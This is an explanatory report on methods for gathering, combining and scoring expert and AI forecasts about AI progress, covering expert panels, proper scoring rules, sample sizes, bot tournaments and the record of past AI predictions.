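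Cooke invented the method, so replication by researchers without a stake in it would be valuable. None of this evidence concerns AI forecasts. The adviser should make the equally weighted forecast her main result and report the performance-weighted one beside it. If the two forecasts differ greatly, she can look for the expert responsible and examine that expert's reasons.

### Test questions for AI experts

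Hanea and Nane sort test questions by how close they are to the subject and by whether their answers exist yet. The best ones are about the subject itself and have answers that will arrive shortly after the panel meets. For the ministry's panel, they might look like this:

| Subject | Answer | Possible question | Hanea and Nane's rating of the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in research | Known soon | What percentage of 200 unpublished research problems in chemistry and biology will the best available AI system solve when a ministry laboratory tests it next month? | Most desirable |
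| AI in research | Exists, but unpublished | Of the experiments that AI systems proposed in ministry-funded laboratories last year, what percentage gave the predicted result? | Reasonable |
| Neighbouring topic | Known soon | What will be the highest score on ARC-AGI-3, using the standard software, three months from today? | Reasonable |
| Neighbouring topic | Exists, but unpublished | How many hours did the average AI training job wait for chips at the national computing centre last quarter? | Last resort |

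Good questions require judgment under uncertainty, not just memory. They should also have the same form as the question of interest, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. This is a problem for the adviser, because the answer to her main question is a single probability and the classical model is normally used with quantities. She could instead ask what percentage of a jury of 200 scientists will, in January 2028, rate the best AI-produced result of 2027 as Nobel-level.

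Percentages close to 0 or 100 need care. An expert who gives 0% as the lowest of the three numbers, the 5th percentile, is claiming a one-in-twenty chance that the true value is below zero, which is impossible. A short practice session usually reveals such mistakes.

The calibration score treats each question as a separate test, which is a bigger problem in AI than in slower-moving fields. One powerful new model could push eight benchmark scores above an expert's ranges in the same week, and the expert's one mistake would be counted as eight. The adviser should therefore mix benchmark questions with questions about laboratories, spending and use. She also has to exclude anyone who has seen the answer, as many company staff may have. Several members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel skip questions because they have inside information.

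The traditional recommendation was to use eight to ten test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 when the experts have a full day to answer no more than 35 questions of interest. They also recommend asking a specialist to help write the test questions, although that person can't then serve on the panel.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is designed more for scale and repetition than for interaction. It began in June 2025, and the organisers plan roughly monthly surveys for at least three years. Across the first three surveys, 339 experts completed at least one, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

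Each survey has five or six questions with written resolution criteria. To forecast an uncertain quantity, panellists usually give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They can enter numbers or drag points on a chart that shows past data. They answer alone, without discussing the questions, and write a rationale for each forecast. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. These times are probably underestimates, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page, even to look something up.

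Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. The organisers add prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. But if only the top few forecasters win prizes, a bold answer that is probably wrong may offer a better chance of winning than an honest one.

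The organisers also adjust for who agreed to take part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to bring these and other shares closer to those of the invited group, and give the four professions equal weight. These adjustments barely changed the results, although people who declined may still hold different opinions.

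The panel is especially useful for tracking changes of mind because it repeats questions. In the summer of 2025, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so a change in membership can't explain the increase. Not everyone moved in the same direction, as 15% of participants raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

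Like interviews, the rationales show why two people gave different numbers. They also let the organisers compare reasons across hundreds of people who answered the same question. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Answers to open questions can also shape later surveys. The organisers asked panellists to name AI's main cognitive limitations, then used common answers, such as made-up facts and a lack of long-term memory, to write a forecasting question for the next survey.

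The average expert rationale is only 92 words long. If an expert writes that "laboratory work will be the bottleneck", nobody can ask which kind of work, how long it takes, or what would speed it up. The organisers also give prizes for good rationales, judged partly by language models using secret criteria. The prizes encourage effort, but some panellists may write what they think the judges will like.

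Misunderstandings are also harder to catch in a panel than in interviews. The organisers had to drop a question about AI in schools because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways. An interviewer might have noticed the problem after two or three conversations, before hundreds of people had answered.

Shared background information can also introduce the same error into every panellist's forecast. For a question about the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI, panellists saw a past figure of 2%, but a later version of the source study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18% by 2030, and nobody knows what it would have been if the panellists had seen the higher figure. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background information makes forecasts less independent.

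An adviser could combine the two methods by reading the rationales first and then interviewing a few people from each end of the range. She could ask someone who gave 3% and someone who gave 60% what they expect to happen in the next year, and why.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of Nobel-level AI by January 2028 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The adviser can take the mean, take the median or pool the odds. To pool the odds, she converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. The second column shows what happens if the most doubtful expert says 0.1% instead of 2%:

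| Rule | Lowest answer 2% | Lowest answer 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Pooled odds | 11.9% | 6.9% |

When one expert's answer changes from 2% to 0.1%, the mean hardly moves, because the two figures are less than two percentage points apart. Pooling the odds instead cuts the group's forecast by two-fifths, because the expert's odds have fallen from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,000. The forecast should fall if the expert knows of an obstacle that can't be removed by 2028, but not if the expert carelessly typed a very small number to mean "no".

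The median limits the effect of careless extreme answers, but it also limits the effect of well-founded ones. It would still be 10% if the most confident expert said 99%. Murphy and colleagues use a simple median for most of their results, noting that it has performed well across many settings. They use the mean when panellists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%. The adviser should choose the rule before she sees the answers.

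Combining ranges is easier to get wrong. If one expert expects Nobel-level AI between 2027 and 2029 and another expects it between 2045 and 2055, averaging the endpoints gives 2036 to 2042, a period that neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities the experts give to each year is better because it keeps both possibilities in the combined forecast.

In a study of food-borne illness, Cooke and colleagues asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533 because a few answers were very high, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

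Averaging probabilities also preserves disagreement. On the question about working hours, the median expert gave a 50% range of 9% to 28% for 2030. The combined distribution's 50% range was wider, at 7% to 35%, because it reflects differences between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert were well calibrated, a combined range would tend to be too wide, but the extra width usually helps when experts are as overconfident as those in Cooke's studies.

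### Time, money and dropout

At the Forecasting Research Institute's rates, one survey of the adviser's 20 experts would cost about $3,300 in fees. The institute itself would pay about $870,000 a year in fees, not counting prizes and staff, if all its experts, superforecasters and members of the public completed every survey. Unpaid participants may answer once, but they are less likely to answer every month.

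The classical model needs fewer people but more work per person. Organisers interview experts one at a time or hold workshops lasting from half a day to three days, and someone has to find test questions and their answers. Cooke and colleagues think it is even harder to find an analyst who can explain the statistics to the experts and to whoever commissioned the study. If the aim is to measure uncertainty, they advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping enough reply.

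Experts can drop out at each new round or survey. The number of experts completing the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's surveys fell by 23% between the first and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. Of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 264 completed both the first and the eighth. Some of the others may have missed only the first or only the eighth.

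Dropout can look like a change of opinion. Suppose 12 of the adviser's experts give 10% in the first round of a Delphi study and eight give 50%, so the mean is 26%. If four of the eight who said 50% then leave, the mean falls to 20%, although nobody has changed an answer. The adviser should compare rounds using only the people who answered both, and ask those who leave for a final number.

With 20 experts and a few weeks, she could collect private estimates and reasons by e-mail, hold a one-hour call to agree on what the question means, and then collect private estimates again. Fifteen test questions would be worth adding if she can find an analyst and if the ministry's laboratories can supply the answers.

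## Scoring a track record

The answers from the adviser's panel run from 2% to 60%. Suppose the expert who said 60% has published forecasts about AI for years and tells her that most of them came true. That may be true, but anyone can be right most of the time by forecasting easy things. Before she gives his 60% more attention than the others' answers, she needs to score his whole record and compare his score with what a simple rule would have scored.

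### Collecting and resolving the forecasts

The evaluator starts by collecting every forecast the expert made in a fixed period, searching his posts, talks and papers herself. He can add to the list but not remove anything. If he revised a forecast, she can score the first version, the last one, or the average over the days the question was open, as long as she applies the same rule throughout. Some forecasts will use the word "likely" instead of a number. She can leave these out and report how many there were, or choose a conversion (70%, say) before she looks at the outcomes.

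Someone who hasn't seen his probabilities should then decide how each question resolved. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. At that rate, 300 questions would take about 65 hours. Their automatic resolver was faster but got four of the 100 checked questions wrong. A single such mistake can badly hurt his score, because a confident forecast that was right then counts as a bad miss.

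### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses a version that doubles these scores, so that 50% scores 0.5. The adviser should therefore check the scale before comparing two published scores.

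A forecaster can't expect to improve a Brier score by misstating a belief. If he believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, the score he should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

His forecast does not affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the adviser used the plain distance between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect to score 0.42 by saying 70% and a better 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would be rewarding exaggeration.

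The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. The expected score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which also reaches its minimum when *p* equals *q*. The two scores differ mainly in how much a confident mistake costs:

| Stated probability of an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
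|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 99% from one of 99.9%, though the second implies a tenth of the risk of being wrong. The logarithmic score is better for forecasts about rare disasters, where this difference matters, but a single forecast of 100% that turns out wrong can ruin a record of several hundred forecasts. The Brier score is adequate for the expert's record.

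As with the panel's prizes, both scores reward honesty only if forecasters care more about their expected score than about coming first.

### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

Suppose the adviser finds 100 resolved forecasts by her expert. He said 80% on 40 questions, and 28 of those events happened. He said 20% on the other 60, and 12 happened. His Brier score is 0.184, which is hard to interpret until she splits it into parts:

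Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + difficulty

To calculate the parts, she groups the forecasts by stated probability.

- Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Here it is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.004.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall (40%), averaged in the same way. Here it is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.060.
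- Difficulty depends only on how often events happened overall. Here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240.

The expert was overconfident when he said 80%, but this barely affected his score. If he had said 70% on those questions, his score would have improved only to 0.180. To improve it much more, he would have to get better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

The split also shows how much missing forecasts can change a score. He was on the wrong side of 50% in 24 cases. If he had supplied the list himself and forgotten ten of those 24, his score would have been 0.133.

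Measured calibration is mostly noise when the groups of forecasts are small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% ten times, anywhere from five to nine of the events can easily happen. "Difficulty" is a misleading name for the last term, although people usually understand it that way, because a set of coin tosses has a difficulty of 0.25 and so does a set in which half the answers are obviously yes and half are obviously no. To learn how hard the questions were, the adviser has to see how other people did on them.

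### Scoring ranges and quantities

Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as a benchmark score or the number of working hours that AI assists. If a forecaster gives a range that should contain the true value half the time, the range's score is its width plus four times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 50% range of 9% to 28%. If the true figure is 18%, that range will score 19, while a narrower range of 15% to 20% will score 5. If the true figure is 35%, the wider range will score 19 + 4 × 7 = 47 and the narrower one 5 + 4 × 15 = 65.

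The multiplier of four also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but it also removes four if the truth lies above the range. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of the truth lying above the range is more than 25%, so the forecaster should stop at the value that has exactly a 25% chance of being too low. For a 90% range, which leaves 5% on each side, the multiplier is 20.

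A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution for a quantity has implicitly given the probability that it will fall below each possible threshold. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores across all these thresholds. For a forecaster who gives a single number, it equals the distance between that number and the true value, so the adviser can compare best guesses with full distributions. Forecasts of dates can be scored the same way. "A 50% chance by 2029" is one of a series of forecasts about the end of 2027, the end of 2028 and so on, and she can score the early ones while she waits for the rest.

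For quantities that grow by doubling, the adviser also needs to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. A forecast of 3 hours for a time horizon that turns out to be 6 is proportionally as wrong as a forecast of 30 hours when the answer is 60. But the second error is ten times as large in hours, so it would dominate the average. With logarithms, the two errors count equally.

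Developers can also game numerical scores. Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting systems (bots) and found that some developers were putting all their probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. If the answer had to be a whole number, this raised the bot's score without improving its forecast. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that lists the possible answers separately. Its software also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the bots' worst numerical forecasts never count against them.

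### Why raw scores mislead

A forecaster who says 5% about every event on a list of unlikely ones, of which 5% happen, gets a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. Anyone who knew how often such events happen could have matched this very good score without reading the questions. A second forecaster answers questions on which yes and no are equally common, each time giving 70% to one answer, and that answer is right 70% of the time. The second forecaster's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, more than four times worse, but only the second forecaster has shown any skill.

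The *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

In the even-odds case, the baseline is to say 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16%. For the list of unlikely events, the baseline is to say 5% every time, so the skill score is zero. The rain forecaster who says 30% every morning scores 0.21, the same as the forecaster in the even-odds case, but has a skill score of zero.

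Real question sets are lopsided in the same way. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues' system could resolve, 29% resolved yes, close to the historical rate on Metaculus. Someone who forecast 29% every time would have scored 0.207, though this baseline has a small unfair advantage because nobody knew the 29% figure in advance. The AI models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.134, 0.149 and 0.179, so their skill scores were about 35%, 28% and 13%. Against a baseline of 50%, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, would have had a skill score of 28%.

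If other people answered the same questions, the adviser can compare the expert with them instead. Metaculus' head-to-head score for two forecasters is 100 × ln(*a*/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one says 60% and the other 70%, the first loses 15.4 points when the event happens and gains 28.8 when it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the first loses about 2.2 points per question on average. A *peer score* extends the comparison to everyone who answered. Researchers often also standardise the scores by subtracting the average on each question and dividing by the spread, so that a few questions with widely varying answers don't dominate the result.

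Relative scores depend on who the other forecasters are, so beating the average entrant in a bot tournament isn't the same achievement as beating the average of ten professionals. Rankings also depend on how the organiser combines the scores. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, FutureSearch's bot had a top-five average score but came 41st, because Metaculus ranks by total score and the bot answered only 51 of 297 questions. Ranking by total score encourages entrants to answer more questions. A bot could have won through a short lucky streak if Metaculus had used the average instead.

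Timing matters too, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) looked at questions open for at least 12 weeks and found that average accuracy rose steadily until the questions resolved. Someone who forecast in the last week could therefore look better than a more skilled person who forecast in the first. Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for timing and for the questions each person chose. One of their methods, item response theory, was borrowed from school testing. It estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones, and gives more weight to the questions that separate them well. These methods measured skill better than the simpler scores used in most earlier studies.

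Adjusting for question difficulty can allow comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* uses adjusted Brier scores because its original superforecasters and the latest AI models had no questions in common. Such a comparison needs a chain of other forecasters to connect the two sets of questions. If an older model answered questions from both sets and its performance has declined, perhaps because its knowledge is out of date, the newer questions will look harder than they are, which will make the newer models look better than they are.

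### How many questions are enough

Suppose a set of events each have a true chance of 70%. Forecaster A says 70% every time and forecaster B says 60%. When an event happens, A's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, A's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). A's average advantage per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation of this advantage is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.092, more than nine times the average. Over *n* independent questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.092/√*n*. At the usual 5% level, the adviser accepts a difference as real only if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means the average has to be about 1.96 standard deviations from zero. That takes

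*n* = (1.96 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 320 questions

Even with 320, she has only about a 50% chance of detecting that A is better, because half the time luck will make A's lead smaller than its average. For an 80% chance, she has to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the number she needs to about 660.

The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are:

| B's forecast when the truth is 70% | Questions for an even chance of detection | Questions for an 80% chance |
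|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,290 | 2,640 |
| 60% | 320 | 660 |
| 50% | 80 | 165 |
| 40% | 36 | 73 |

In a contest of only 50 questions, B beats A if 32 or fewer of the events happen, which has a 22% chance of happening. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports similar results from 1,000 simulated contests, with varied questions, between a forecaster who always knew the true probability and others whose forecasts contained random errors. Over 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. One with errors half as large, whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, won about 24% of the time.

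This also explains why published rules of thumb differ. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 to tell a good forecaster from a great one. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and has built a system for producing questions in bulk, so it benefits from the larger number, but the calculation above supports both. With 100 questions, there is an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 26 percentage points, and with 1,000 there is the same chance of detecting a gap of about 8.

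The adviser calculates the difference between her expert's score and the baseline's on each question and looks at how much the differences vary. Against a baseline that always forecasts 40%, his average advantage is 0.056, with a 95% interval from about 0.004 to 0.108. His skill score is therefore 23%, with an interval from about 2% to 45%. She has reason to think he is better than the baseline, but she can't tell precisely by how much.

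Even this assumes that his 100 questions are independent. AI questions rarely are, because one strong new model can settle many of them at once. The formula for correlated experts also applies to questions. If 320 questions fall into 40 groups of eight, and the forecaster's advantages correlate at 0.5 within each group, then each group gives as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent questions. All 320 together give as much as about 71, so the adviser would need more than 1,400 questions to get the information she expected from 320.

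Questions that are worded differently can still depend on the same event. When Bosse and colleagues had a model compare random pairs of questions on the same topic, it rated only 2% as quite similar. But 121 of their 1,499 questions were about diplomacy in the Gaza war, and a single ceasefire could have decided dozens of them. The adviser should group her expert's forecasts by the development that would settle them, such as the release of a new model, and report the number of groups beside the number of forecasts. She can then calculate the interval with each group as one observation.

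### Does accuracy last?

A forecaster's score is useful for judging their new forecasts only if accuracy persists. The best evidence that it does comes from geopolitical tournaments. In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a contest between research teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters. Each season lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions, after which the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study that found superforecasters could discriminate between events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

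If their first-season results had been luck, the superforecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year. But the project also helped them improve after selecting them, so their later results overstate how much of their original advantage came from their own skill.

Himmelstein and colleagues studied a later contest, in which the organisers assigned forecasters to research teams at random. Each of its two seasons lasted six to eight months. At the start of a season, when few questions had resolved, psychological tests taken beforehand helped predict later accuracy, and measures of intelligence predicted it consistently. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the stronger predictor. The researchers also used past accuracy and test scores to weight each forecaster in a combined forecast, and this worked on data they hadn't used to set the weights.

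Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill and sorted them into five types, which they list roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. accuracy on resolved questions;
2. closeness to other people's forecasts, which needs no outcomes;
3. behaviour, such as how many questions people answer and how often they update;
4. results on tests of reasoning, thinking style and personality;
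5. expertise, including education, publications, media appearances, tests of subject knowledge and confidence in one's own knowledge.

Expertise ranks last among these predictors of accuracy, which is a problem for her because she chose her 20 experts by their publications and jobs. She still had reason to ask them rather than random members of the public. Everyone in these tournaments could look up the facts, which may have narrowed the specialists' advantage, and an expert can explain what is slowing down a laboratory without being good at probabilities. But a score is a better guide than a long list of publications when she is deciding whose probabilities to trust. All these relationships are correlations, so frequent updating may be a sign of a careful forecaster without making anyone more accurate.

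Most of the tournament questions were about geopolitics and resolved within months, so they test short-term skill at ordinary questions. The evidence for that skill is strong because different researchers have found persistent skill in different contests.

### Choosing the baseline

How good a track record looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. If it turns out to be 5 hours, a "no change" forecast of 1.5 hours would be off by 1.7 doublings and the expert's forecast by 0.6, so the expert's error would be about two-thirds smaller. But the expert would have almost no advantage over the long-run trend, which gave about the same figure.

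For a quantity that has been growing for years, the trend is a fairer baseline than "no change", because no informed person expects the growth to stop right away. The adviser must fit the trend to data from before the forecast and decide in advance how far back to go. Because AI has accelerated recently, a trend fitted to the last two years can give a very different forecast from one fitted to the last six. "No change" suits yes-or-no questions about laws, mergers and sudden breakthroughs, which usually don't happen by any given deadline.

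A crowd's forecast is a harder baseline to beat. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has been among the ten best entries on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Few individuals beat it for long. But a forecaster can see the crowd's number, and by mostly copying it he can get about the same score without showing any skill of his own. The adviser should therefore compare each forecast with the crowd's at the time it was made, and check whether the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd when they differed.

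Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, ran this test on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasting systems. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the AI systems see the current market price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still pass a test at the 5% level by luck.

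### AI forecasting systems as a baseline

By the end of 2026, an adviser can also compare a human expert with an AI forecasting system, which will answer any number of questions within minutes. She needs to know how good these systems are to judge what it means for an expert to match one.

Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. The results are average head-to-head scores per question, and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

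| Season | Bots against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

In the latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. (The last interval in the table is calculated from that p-value.) The bots have clearly closed most of the gap since mid-2025, but the results from neither 2026 season show that the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the interval included an advantage like that of 70% over 60% for either team.

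Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, which avoids picking bots that had merely been lucky on the questions used for the comparison. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast separately in the last hour and a half and so had slightly more recent news. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

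The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027, so parity came somewhat early but well within the interval.

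Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally work and update in teams. The company also suspects that AI systems are repeating market prices, since the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but these are serious objections. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true of 2025 but not of the two seasons of 2026.

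Early results can also make AI systems look better than they are. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. A month later, after more questions had resolved, only one did. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. One contest, like any short record, is weak evidence about who is better.

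The best AI systems are close to professional forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months, though the evidence that they are ahead is weak. They are a demanding baseline for experts and are cheap to run, so the adviser can give a system the same open questions as her experts and score both as the questions resolve.

The adviser can't simply run today's system on her expert's old questions, because it may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them online. Bosse and colleagues partly solved this by saving their web research results in October 2025, before the questions resolved. A model released later could then forecast from the saved material, with instructions to treat October as the current date. The saved material keeps later news out of the search results, but the model may still have learned the outcomes in training, so the adviser also needs to know when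 its training data ends.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. It also reports that experts still thought the systems worse than top superforecasters in November 2026. If the adviser asks a system how a change in her ministry's funding would affect the chance of Nobel-level AI, its good score on questions about elections and interest rates is weak evidence that its answer is reliable.

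## How past forecasts about AI have scored

Most of the evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from questions about geopolitics. The adviser is asking about AI, so she also needs to know how accurate past forecasts about AI have been and in which direction they usually missed.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reported that experts' dates for human-level AI look just like everyone else's. They used an early version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection, which held 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

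The predicted years for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting the date. They had expected this, because people's judgments improve when they soon find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI don't find out soon. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it could still save them. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

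The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive* points out that the published data has no column for expertise. One column records how each person arrived at a date, and exactly 62 predictions have the entry "expert authority", which covers both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, a journalist, as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made the mistake.

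Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data is very sparse, as Armstrong himself says, but the groups no longer look alike. This removes the original reason for thinking that the researchers knew nothing extra, though it doesn't mean their dates are more accurate.

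The fifteen failed predictions are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong and the rest were still open. A prediction of AI in 2035 could not yet be scored, even if it turns out to be correct. Until human-level AI arrives, the resolved predictions in a record like this will all be failures, however skilled the forecasters are. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old predictions with new ones.

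The disagreement between the dates is the part of the finding that holds up. If one person says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts that many individual dates must be off by decades, but argues that the whole spread of dates could still be informative.

### The tournament of 2022

A better test needs questions that can come out either way. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote 172 questions for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

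The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results. Three are language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

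| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so together they count for little more than a single question, which would give odds of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' numbers. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1.

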